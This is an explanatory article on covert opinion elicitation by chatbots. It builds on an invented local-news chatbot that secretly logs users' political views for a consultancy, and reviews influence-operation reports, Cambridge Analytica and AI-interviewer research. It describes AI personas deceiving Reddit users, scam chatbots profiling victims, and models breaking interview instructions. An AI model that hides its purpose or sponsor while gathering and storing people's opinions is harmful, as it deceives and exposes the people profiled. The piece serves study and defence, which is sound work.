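# Conversational AI as a covert means of eliciting opinions and building audience profiles

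## What is covert opinion elicitation by a chatbot?

Covert opinion elicitation means drawing out people's opinions through conversation while hiding who is asking, why, or the fact that someone is collecting the answers. Human interviewers and intelligence officers have long done this. Chatbots built on large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) can now do it too, because they can discuss almost any subject, ask sensible follow-up questions and summarise the replies. The usual result is an audience profile, a stored estimate of what a person or group believes, cares about or responds to. Campaigns, governments and companies all have uses for such profiles, which they can also build openly with ordinary surveys.

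### The chain from contact to use

The *Tarrow Valley Courier*, an invented example, is a website that offers free local news and a chatbot that answers questions about road closures, school places and council meetings. A label above the chat window identifies the chatbot as an AI. Users cannot see the system prompt, the standing instructions that the site's owner (the deployer) has written for the model. In it, the deployer tells the model to learn each user's views on immigration and tax during normal conversation, and to log them. A political consultancy pays for the site, and nothing on the site mentions the consultancy or the log.

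A resident asks the chatbot why the swimming pool now closes at six. The chatbot explains that the council cut the pool's budget, and asks what she would have done in the council's place. She replies that she would rather pay a bit more than lose the evening sessions. The model infers that she would accept higher local taxes in return for services, and adds this to the record attached to her account. A few weeks later, the consultancy uses the record to decide which leaflet to send her.

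The chain has six links: contact, question, answer, inference, stored profile and use. Any of them can fail.

Contact is the easiest part to believe. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that weekly use of AI chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford's announcement. Partisan sites that look like local papers also exist, so the chatbot is the invented part of the *Courier*. In 2019, Columbia Journalism Review's *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* described a network of at least 450 local and business news sites. One organisation had set up at least 189 of them within a year, and the investigators listed gathering data for political targeting among the uses such networks could have. More recently, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, linked 358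 AI-written sites to a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers.

Making a chatbot ask for opinions takes very little engineering. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, made ordinary chatbots seek personal details by changing only the system prompt. Getting a sincere answer is less certain, since a user can ignore the question, joke or lie. Inferring the user's other opinions from that answer is less reliable still. For example, one remark about a swimming pool is weak evidence of someone's views on tax and no evidence of their views on immigration.

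The *Courier* can easily store what users say, because the chatbot runs on the owner's site and the owner has the transcripts. A deployer who builds on another company's platform needs a way to get the data out, which the platforms provide. OpenAI, for example, lets outsiders build customised versions of ChatGPT and connect them to external services through tools called Actions. The model reads a description of the data an Action requests and sends that data to the outside server, where OpenAI may no longer be able to see or control it. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,592 Actions gathered in May 2024. A fifth of them collected ten or more items of data. Nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of what they collected, but only 5.8% clearly disclosed their data collection practices overall. The study relied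 on the Actions' written specifications and privacy policies and did not run the Actions, and most of the data was unrelated to politics. The findings are evidence of how easily a deployer can keep a log without disclosing it, but not of how often deployers log political opinions.

The leaflet is only one possible use of the log. The consultancy might never look at individuals, and might instead learn that people in one part of the valley bring up rents whenever the subject is immigration. The elicitation is still covert even if nobody reads the log.

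### Three arrangements

The *Courier* is a deployed assistant with hidden instructions. Users come to it, usually for help with something else, and often get real help. The deployer gets a steady supply of conversations and a natural excuse for follow-up questions, but only with people who choose to use the service.

A persona account is a social media or messaging account that presents an invented person or organisation as real. It approaches people where they already are, asking questions in public threads or private messages. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) reported accounts that posed as American voters and posted what were in effect polling questions, though a human can run such an account as easily as a model can.

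A University of Zurich experiment gives an idea of how well a model can pass in this role. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the researchers' semi-automated accounts commented on 1,061 posts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In a complaint covered by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators said the accounts' personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Over four months, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, however, so the personas did not run unattended. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) makes the same distinction for whole campaigns, between those that humans lead using AI and "swarms" of AI personas that coordinate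 and adapt among themselves. It finds no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

In the third arrangement, human operators hold the conversation with the target, and the model only drafts or translates their questions and sorts the replies. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) reported on users who used a fake news outlet and a fake consultancy as cover, and had ChatGPT translate messages apparently meant to draw information out of strangers. CyberScoop described a similar case, in which ChatGPT wrote emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. This arrangement scales less well because a person has to manage each exchange, but it is harder for targets to recognise because they are dealing with a real person.

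### What makes elicitation covert

Whether a chatbot elicits opinions covertly depends on three separate disclosures. Identity disclosure tells people that they are talking to an AI, purpose disclosure tells them what their answers are for, and sponsor disclosure tells them who is paying. A conversation can include one of these and omit the others, so the obvious test of whether people knew they were talking to a bot is a poor one on its own.

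| Conversation | Identity | Purpose | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interviewer that introduces itself, its study and its university | Open | Open | Open |
| The *Courier*'s chatbot | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Telephone poll for an unnamed candidate | Human caller | Open | Closed |
| Persona account run by a model | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Human operator at a false consultancy, with a model drafting | Human, under a false name | False | False |

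The *Courier*'s label is accurate, but users who read it learn nothing about the log. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves would not help in the case in the last row, because no chatbot is talking.

Telephone polls are a difficult case. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) notes that legitimate political pollsters often decline to name the candidate or party behind a survey, because the name could bias the answers. Respondents therefore lack a fact that might have changed their minds about taking part. But they know they are being polled and that someone will count their answers, so they can refuse or choose their words. The *Courier*'s user can do neither, because she thinks she is only talking about a swimming pool. Purpose therefore seems the most important of the three, and a hidden sponsor does much more harm when the purpose is hidden too.

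Purpose disclosure is also the easiest to fake. The *Courier* could notify users that conversations "help improve our service", which would be true in a sense, but a user would learn nothing she needed to know from it.

Some cases are close to the edge of this definition. Many ordinary assistants ask follow-up questions, and companies often keep the transcripts. That alone is not covert elicitation, because the questions were not asked to learn the person's politics. If the company later searches the old transcripts for political views, users have a serious complaint, but the practice is closer to social listening.

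Social listening means collecting and analysing what people have already posted in public, without asking them anything. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, that asked for proposals for large-scale systems to monitor social media conversations. Social listening only covers what people choose to post, and many people never post about politics. Someone who asks questions can reach those people and choose the subject.

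Persuasion is also different from elicitation, although the same software can do both. The purpose of the Zurich accounts was to change opinions. For one group of users, a model estimated each person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and a second step used the estimates to tailor the reply. The experiment therefore used attribute inference (estimating an unstated trait from other things a person says) to build profiles and then used those profiles, all without eliciting anything. The profiles made little difference. Tailored comments changed the poster's mind 18% of the time, compared with 17% for untailored AI comments and about 3% for human comments.

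### Elicitation and disguised research before language models

Intelligence officers worked out how to do this in conversation long ago. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as collecting information that is not readily available, without raising suspicion that anyone is after specific facts. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021), a US defence security agency's leaflet warning contractors' staff, lists the habits that make people talk, including the wish to be polite to strangers, the urge to correct a mistake and the tendency to underestimate the value of information. The last of these applies best to opinions, since hardly anyone thinks of a remark about a swimming pool as something to protect. According to the leaflet, harmless pieces of information gathered over a long period can add up to what the elicitor wanted. One method it lists is a survey with a benign stated purpose that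 mixes the few questions that matter with others that do not. These methods take patience, and a chatbot removes the limit on how many conversations an officer can have.

Political campaigns developed a different deception, the push poll. The caller claims to be conducting a survey but aims to spread a message, usually a nasty one, to as many voters as possible. According to AAPOR, a push poll asks one or a few questions about a single candidate or issue, and may go to many thousands of people. A real survey that tests campaign messages may also contain harsh claims about a candidate, but it typically interviews between 400 and 1,500 people from a random sample and asks for their age, education and party, because someone intends to analyse the replies. Push-poll callers don't need the answers, whereas the *Courier* keeps them while pretending not to measure opinion.

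Fundraisers have also disguised their appeals as research. AAPOR (2017) criticised a Trump/Pence campaign web survey about the news media that ended with a request for donations, a practice known as "frugging". AAPOR's ethics code prohibits selling, fundraising and campaigning under the guise of research. AAPOR objects partly because people tricked by a false survey are less willing to answer a real one.

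### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known precedent for building political profiles from innocent-looking questions is the Facebook personality quiz used by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that was part of the British SCL group. The *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Noah Phillips and issued by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2019, describes how it worked. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran an app that asked people survey questions and requested access to their Facebook data. In the summer of 2014, a survey company recruited Americans to take part for a few dollars each. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid the costs, over $500,000, and added their own questions, including several on national security for a client interested in the subject.

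About half the participants at first refused access to their Facebook data. The organisers then added an assurance that the app would not download names or other identifiable information. But the app did collect each user's Facebook ID, which links directly to the person's profile.

Kogan used the survey answers and the users' Facebook "likes" to train an algorithm that could estimate personality from likes alone. At the time, Facebook also let such apps collect data on users' friends, so the algorithm could score people who had never seen the survey. The scores also covered political orientation, voting frequency and views on controversial issues, and the partners matched them to US voter records. According to the FTC, the app took data from 250,000 to 270,000 US users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. The ICO (2020), the UK's data protection regulator, reports about 300,000 users worldwide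 and, by Facebook's estimate, up to 87 million people in all.

The FTC held that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users. The company had gone bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so nobody contested the facts. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain and $5 billion in a related American case about its privacy controls. The ICO also reported that Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, was disqualified from acting as a company director for seven years.

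The ICO was unimpressed by the quality of the profiles. It found mostly standard, freely available software, and staff who doubted what their leadership was telling the public. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were likely much less accurate for anyone else. The ICO also concluded that the quiz data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because the data Kogan shared with the company covered American voters.

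Nobody has shown that the profiles changed votes. The ICO thought that their purpose was probably targeted advertising and suspected some use in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine which data, if any, was used in a given part of a campaign. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist, told a US Senate committee in May 2018 that no public evidence suggested Cambridge Analytica's profiling or targeting had been effective, as Tufts Now reported. According to AEI's *Cambridge Analytica a redux*, the Trump campaign's digital director and the firm's former product chief both denied using personality-based targeting in 2016, though both had a personal stake in the matter. A small effect could have escaped notice because staff had deleted data before the investigators arrived and several senior figures refused interviews.

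The quiz differs from the *Courier* in two ways that affect how well it can serve as a guide. The quiz's users knew they were filling in a questionnaire, even if they did not know for whom, while the *Courier*'s users do not know there is one. Also, almost no one in the quiz's database had answered any questions, so nearly all the scores were guesses based on the pages people had liked, whereas each *Courier* profile is based on something the person typed.

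## Have influence operations used questions to learn what people think?

Influence operations (coordinated efforts to affect public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them) have asked people questions, and one may have done so to learn what divides American voters. But no public report up to early December 2026 confirms a case of software asking large numbers of people about their politics and storing the answers.

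Most of the evidence comes from threat reports that technology companies publish after catching people misusing their products or running fake accounts. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote the most relevant ones. Unlike a social media platform, an AI company can see what the operators typed into the model, their translations and sometimes their reports to their superiors, but it usually can't see what they did next.

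### Polling voters from fake accounts

Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, published in April 2024, describes accounts on X that posed as American voters and posted polling questions. Some dated from 2012 or 2013 but began posting under their current personas only in early 2023, so Microsoft suspected that someone had recently bought or repurposed them. The accounts posted almost entirely about American domestic issues such as drugs, immigration and racial tension, and often asked followers whether they agreed. Some posted about presidential candidates and asked whether followers supported those candidates.

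Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party ran the accounts. In intelligence writing, that phrase usually means the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. Microsoft described a small but steady increase in such accounts and gave no total. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the report disinformation.

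The purpose of the questions is less certain than the attribution. In the blog post announcing the report, Microsoft wrote that the questions indicated a deliberate effort to learn which voters support what and which topics divide them most. In the full report, it suggested more cautiously that the accounts may have wanted more engagement, or possibly some insight into Americans' views. Either aim would produce the same posts, because questions are also an easy way to get replies.

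Nextgov/FCW's *China-backed operatives used fake social profiles to gauge US political division* (2024) quotes one of the questions, about a border bill that had recently failed. The account called the bill "a $75 Billion handout to Ukraine and Israel", complained that only $20 billion would go to the American border, and asked for people's reactions. Nobody could use the replies to estimate how many Americans supported the bill, because the post told people what to think before asking them and the people most likely to see it already followed the account. However, the replies could show which wording makes people angry, and an operation that wants to deepen divisions might find that more useful than an estimate of support. This is a reason to take the intelligence-gathering explanation seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone analysed the replies.

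Outsiders could see the contact, the questions and any public replies. Microsoft reported nothing about whether the operators drew inferences from the replies, stored profiles or used what they learned. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that some of the accounts had thousands of followers, and that those followings had doubled or tripled after Microsoft first detected the accounts.

AI had only a small part in what Microsoft saw. The accounts sometimes used generative AI to enhance their images, but Microsoft did not report that a model wrote the questions, chose whom to ask or read the replies. A person could have written the questions in a few minutes.

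### Extracting information from chosen people

Human operators drew political information out of Americans in private conversations well before chatbots could help. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. According to the US Justice Department's February 2018 indictment, its staff posed as Americans and talked online with a member of a Texas grassroots group. They learned from this person to focus on "purple" states, where either party might win, and commonly used the term afterwards.

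The indictment also describes an internal list of more than 100 real Americans whom the company's personas had contacted. The staff recorded each person's contact details, a summary of their political views and the tasks they had been asked to do. The staff built these audience profiles at least partly through covert conversation, although they mainly wanted recruits for their activities. The case against the company never went to trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

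"VAGue Focus", the operation with the fake news outlet and fake consultancy, used ChatGPT for similar work. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that the users wrote their prompts in Chinese, mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. They ran X accounts that posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts, and had ChatGPT write many of the posts and biographies. They also had it translate instructions saying that their consultancy, Visionary Advisory Group, wanted information about US economic and financial policy and would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview. Other translated messages offered money for classified documents.

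The evidence of purpose is much better here than in Microsoft's case, because the users described their organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. OpenAI also found some of the approaches online, as public replies to journalists and researchers, but it could not trace others that appeared to be private messages. OpenAI had too little evidence to judge whether this part of the operation worked, so nobody outside the operation knows whether anyone gave a paid interview.

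The emails offering paid consultations to US state officials and policy analysts came from a separate operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) named "Silver Lining Playbook". The users, who were probably in China, claimed to work for Nimbus Hub Consulting in Hong Kong. They used ChatGPT to write emails that praised each recipient's public-sector experience and offered well-paid but vaguely described advisory work, and they tried to move the conversation quickly to a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of a target's LinkedIn profile so that ChatGPT could personalise the email. Another asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video.

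OpenAI found no evidence that any target replied, and could not establish whether the users had sent the emails. It thought the operation might be an attempt to recruit people for a foreign government. If so, the consultation was partly a pretext, and the operators may have cared more about who was willing to answer than about the first answers themselves.

Both sets of operators seem to have wanted expert knowledge and access, which few people can supply. That helps explain why they could offer so much money and write to people one at a time. Neither operation is known to have let a model conduct the conversation. The Nimbus Hub users researched the person first and used what they found to start a conversation, the reverse of the *Courier*'s order.

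### Listening without asking

An operation can also learn what people think by reading what they post. The February 2026 report has the most detailed account of this, from a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. ChatGPT refused to help plan one of these campaigns. The status reports mentioned analysing and profiling targets and monitoring people with AI. According to one, 300 operators worked on such campaigns in the user's province alone. Another described experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, language models from China that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

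OpenAI could not confirm the claim about these models, but it found support for several of the user's other claims. One status report described a hashtag campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and investigators found the same rare hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. Another described a fake obituary for a living dissident, which matched a 2023 Voice of America report. Investigators can check claims like these because posts are public, but they can't look up a profile on a police computer. The user's accuracy about the posts makes the profiling more believable but doesn't confirm it.

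These profiles had a different purpose from the *Courier*'s. The user described campaigns to identify, pressure and silence critics, sometimes through their families or employers. Officers running such campaigns need to know who a critic is and where they are vulnerable. They can often learn the critic's opinions from the posts that attracted the officers' attention.

Other users asked ChatGPT to help design monitoring systems. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of accounts it calls "Tech and Tariffs", which mostly produced comments and cartoons criticising US policy. The group also asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, analyse videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting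 it. OpenAI also recalled an earlier request from Chinese government entities for help with a proposal to track the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. These requests are good evidence that somebody wanted such systems, but OpenAI did not report that anyone had built the one "Tech and Tariffs" asked about.

In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University published their findings on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company. In the documents, GoLaxy described collecting social media data to profile people and using realistic personas to send them tailored messages. The researchers also reported that the company had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the allegations. The documents are fairly strong evidence that the company compiled profiles, but weaker evidence about the personas, because a company may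 exaggerate how well its product works. The documents do not establish that a GoLaxy persona ever questioned an American about politics and stored the reply.

Operators can also learn from reactions to their own material. The other group of accounts in the June 2026 report, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans complaining that data centres were raising electricity prices. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. One of their work reports proposed combining ordinary Facebook posts with paid advertisements and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. An operator who publishes several versions of a message can see from the platform's statistics which one gets the most clicks or comments, and from whom, without asking any questions. This is probably one reason direct questions are so rare in threat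 reports.

### Russian fronts with researchers and experts

A research institute would be a good cover for asking political questions, because people expect researchers to ask them. In 2026, OpenAI exposed two such fronts used by Russian operators, but there is no good evidence that either collected opinions.

The first, the International Burke Institute, called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, described ChatGPT users in Russia who wrote social media posts promoting the institute's website. The site had an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, and articles under the names of real academics. OpenAI checked 36 of these articles and found that the site had copied 34 from elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*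 reported that at least three of the listed experts had worked for the council, and that none of them had heard of the institute. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the institute rejected the allegations.

The operators interacted with real people by generating replies to Substack users, but these replies typically asked people to follow the institute's channel rather than for their opinions. One operator also repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian-language summaries of activity on a set of Telegram channels, including some that shared the institute's posts. OpenAI reported no surveys or stored profiles.

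The second front, the Social Research Center, is harder to classify. It presented itself as a platform for research on Indian communities in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that Russian operatives appeared to control it through an invented person. They recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know who employed them and did their research in good faith. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operatives called this invented person Mia Clark, and the centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research.

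Neither Antoniuk nor Lautman says whether the staff interviewed or surveyed anyone. If they did, the covert elicitation would have been unusually convincing, because the interviewers would have been sincere and unable to reveal the real sponsor even if asked. But research on a diaspora can also rely on published sources, so the original articles don't prove that the staff questioned anyone.

An Iranian operation described in the same October announcement used seven invented journalists, another identity well suited to asking questions. According to Antoniuk, the operators used them to pitch articles to editors, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that outlets had published or republished. Antoniuk does not mention any interviews.

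### A chatbot that questioned people for a scam

The closest known case of automated questioning by a persona was a romance scam, not a political operation. OpenAI's February 2026 report described "Date Bait", a scam that targeted Indonesian men and was very probably run from Cambodia. The scammers advertised a fake dating and escort service to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram through a tracking link.

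On Telegram, human operators and automated software continued the conversation. A human "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, then pressed the man to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on each target, including a "kill" value, their estimate of how much money they could take from that person at the end.

This operation completed every step, from contacting targets to using their profiles, and OpenAI thought it was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. It is the best evidence that criminals can make a persona chatbot part of a working business, but much weaker evidence that someone could use one for political profiling. The men had responded to an advertisement for a dating service and expected questions about their preferences, so the receptionist did not have to steer an unrelated conversation toward them. OpenAI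 also did not explain whether the answers to the menu affected the later estimates. Finally, someone who estimates political views may never learn whether the estimates were right, whereas a scammer finds out quickly by seeing whether the target pays.

### Reach and the limits of threat reports

OpenAI usually rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. The scale runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation's material has spread. Category 1 material stays on one platform and doesn't reach a wider audience. In Category 2, it appears on several platforms, with little sign that real people are sharing or engaging with it. In Category 3, it begins to reach real audiences on several platforms, and in Category 4, it appears in mainstream media. In Category 5, celebrities spread it, and Category 6 involves a change in policy or a call for violence.

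None of the five operations that OpenAI reported in May 2024 was rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). "Dark Clark", the wider Russian operation that included the Social Research Center, reached Category 5 in October 2026. Lautman noted that OpenAI had never before reported disrupting an operation at that level.

| Operation | Breakout rating | Known attempts to collect opinions or information |
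|---|---|---|
| VAGue Focus | Low 2, for its public activity only | Approaches to journalists, researchers and others |
| Silver Lining Playbook | No rating | Draft emails to officials and analysts |
| Date Bait | No rating | Chatbot questions about dating preferences |
| Tech and Tariffs | 1 | Request for a monitoring system |
| International Burke Institute | Low 3 | None |
| Dark Clark | 5 | Original research of unclear content |

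The scale is of little use for judging elicitation because it measures only what an operation puts out. A chatbot that questioned a million people and published nothing would have no spread to rate. OpenAI recognised this problem when it assessed VAGue Focus, and rated only the public part of the operation.

The evidence behind the reports is also limited because OpenAI often depends on what the operators typed, and operators have reasons to exaggerate. Those behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and some of these inflated their successes or took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Lautman. Still, Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that the operators' reports provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Claims in such reports are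 most useful when investigators can match them to something outside the chat, as they did with the Japanese hashtag.

Companies also choose which cases to publish, and may have a stake in them. The June 2026 report, for example, covered campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself. The findings may still be right, but outsiders can't check the chat logs behind them.

The largest gap is activity that no reporting company can see. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that it is only one part of the AI ecosystem, and the operators it catches often also use other companies' models. Anyone can read the questions a persona account posts in public, so a researcher would have a fair chance of noticing a large polling campaign on X. Private messages are visible mainly to the platform that carries them. If the *Courier* ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the conversations would not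 pass through an AI company or a social media platform. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore very weak evidence that no such site exists.

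## Do people tell an AI interviewer more than they tell a questionnaire?

People usually write more for an AI interviewer than in a survey's text box, and they give more reasons for their opinions. There is little evidence that they are more honest with it or that the results measure their opinions more accurately. The participants in these studies had agreed to answer questions and generally knew that software was asking them, so the results may not predict what people would tell the *Courier*.

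### Why the way of asking changes the answer

People may answer the same question differently depending on who or what asks it. One reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that will look good to the asker. For example, people overstate how well informed they are and understate illness, lawbreaking and money problems. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a paper on health surveys, distinguishes deliberate attempts to make a good impression from self-deception, where people believe their own flattering answers. Anonymity affects only the deliberate kind, so a more private way of asking can remove only part of the bias.

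In a self-administered survey, people read the questions and enter the answers themselves, with no interviewer to impress. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau's *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008) is an unusually good test of whether this makes people more truthful, because the researchers could check the answers against university records. They asked recent graduates about their studies, including embarrassing matters such as poor grades. Graduates admitted more, and answered more accurately, on a web form than to a human interviewer on the telephone. Automated telephone calls came in between.

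*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, a 2015 experiment, compared human with automated interviewers and text with voice. Across 15 questions, people gave more unflattering answers to automated interviewers than to humans, and more by text than by voice. The effects varied by question. Automation made a clear difference for drinking, religious attendance and newspaper reading, while text made a difference for smoking, exercise and number of sexual partners.

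Later research gives less support to the idea that computers themselves make people candid. *Meta-analysis in a digitalized world* lists two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that found no difference in socially desirable answering between paper questionnaires and computer or web ones. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* reports that early studies were promising but later meta-analyses found no benefit. These findings are compatible with the graduates' behaviour, because the benefit seems to come from removing the human interviewer, and a paper form has no interviewer either.

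Even that benefit is not reliable. *Mode Effects Between Telephone and Web Interviews* cites research in which people reported fewer symptoms of depression when an interviewer took part. But *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* found almost identical scores on a standard test of socially desirable answering across all five formats in its title.

No human is present when a chatbot asks the questions, but the software behaves somewhat like one, so people may still try to impress it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review written mostly by employees of a company that builds AI interviewers, cites a finding by Rhim and colleagues that more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more about themselves. These chatbots also slightly increased social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

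A closed question offers a list of answers, which makes replies easy to count but limits people to what the researcher thought of. An open question lets people answer in their own words, but it takes more effort, especially on a phone, and many people give short or vague replies. A human interviewer can respond with a probe, a follow-up question that asks for more detail or checks the meaning. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* that web surveys could previously use only probes written in advance. A language model can write one after reading the answer.

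### How an AI interviewer works

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes a simple system that other researchers can copy. The researcher writes a topic guide, which sets out the subject, the parts of the interview and roughly how many questions to ask. It also sets the opening question, which is the same for everyone. In the paper's interviews about the 2024 US presidential election, for example, the model began by asking whether the person intended to vote.

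After each reply, the program sends the model the guide and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next question. The model has general instructions to let the respondent raise topics, ask for concrete examples, find out why the person holds a view, and never suggest an answer. When the model has covered the guide, or the respondent wants to stop, the model produces a code instead of a question, which causes the program to close the chat.

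Some designs give the model less freedom. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, wrote the main questions and let the model add a limited number of follow-ups. They ran a small, freely available model on their own computers, so no AI company saw the interviews. The model worked less smoothly than a commercial system might have. On the first day it repeated questions, and in one interview it wrote long off-topic passages, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system.

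Larger models also break their instructions. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, told their model to ask one question at a time and no more than three follow-ups. It broke a rule in about half the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, found that instructions written for GPT-4o worked badly with the newer GPT-5, which asked too many follow-ups and let the conversation lose focus, so they went back to GPT-4o. These problems are manageable, and Austin and colleagues estimated the computing cost at less than one US cent per interview.

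### Longer answers and more reasons

Austin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on political opinions. In December 2024, they randomly assigned 2,243 US adults to five groups and asked about tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally under certain conditions. One group answered only closed questions. Another answered the same closed questions and then a fixed open question asking why they held their position. The other three groups talked to an AI interviewer, one before the closed questions, one after them and one instead of them.

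People who talked to the AI wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs than people who got the fixed "why" question, so their answers were more than twice as long. They also gave an average of 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs, so at least some of the extra text added substance.

Geiecke and Jaravel found an even larger increase in length, 142%, but on a less political subject. They asked 466 Americans, chosen to resemble the US population, what made their lives meaningful. Those randomly assigned to an AI interviewer wrote 460 words on average, compared with 190 for those given open text boxes. Two sociology doctoral students compared 20 interviews with 20 text-box responses of similar rank by length, and judged the interview more informative three-quarters of the time.

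Barari and colleagues' chatbot probed much less, at most once per question. They randomly divided 1,800 American participants into three groups and asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and jobs. The chatbot did not probe the first group, asked the second whether it had classified their answers correctly, and asked the third to elaborate or clarify. A single request to elaborate made people's opinions considerably more specific and more likely to include an explanation. It did not make them more relevant or complete, and most of the words it added were ones other participants had also used.

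Much of the difference in length may come from asking more questions. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained human, about times when they had needed help with their studies. The typical interview took 28 to 29 minutes with either interviewer, but the AI took about 3 seconds to produce each question and the humans took 39. As a result, the AI asked an average of 31 questions, while the humans asked 14. The AI collected about 65% more text overall, although individual answers tended to be shorter. The researchers found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but the experiment was too small to rule out a fairly large one.

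The same problem affects the other comparisons. Austin and colleagues set several follow-ups against a single "why", and Geiecke and Jaravel set a long conversation against three text boxes. Geiecke and Jaravel also mention an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues (2025) that handled this better by comparing tailored follow-ups with fixed ones. People were more satisfied with the tailored interview, but their answers were no richer on the researchers' measures. If that result holds up, asking follow-ups matters more than tailoring them, and a fairly crude chatbot could collect nearly as much as a sophisticated one.

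### Are the answers more honest?

People can be just as dishonest in a long answer as in a short one. To show that people are more honest with an AI, researchers would need to check answers against something like the university records, or at least randomly assign participants to an AI or a human and ask questions with embarrassing answers. None of the recent experiments described here did either. Their evidence on honesty consists mostly of what participants said about the experience.

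Geiecke and Jaravel's French study is the most relevant to politics. An AI interviewed 422 voters in the last week of June 2024, just before a parliamentary election in which polls suggested the far right might win a majority. It asked why they supported their party, whether they were mainly rejecting the others, and whether they thought other parties' voters were reasonable. Afterwards, 49% said they would prefer an AI for a similar interview in future, 15% preferred a human and 36% did not mind. Several of those who preferred the AI said it did not judge them.

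Feeling unjudged could plausibly make people more candid, but the study cannot show that it did, because it had no comparison group that talked to a human or filled in text boxes. The sample also leaned heavily to the left, with 66% planning to vote for left-wing parties, compared with 28% of voters on election day. Only 14% planned to vote for the far right, which won 29%. If far-right supporters are especially worried about what an interviewer will think of them, the study included relatively few of the people for whom an AI might make the most difference.

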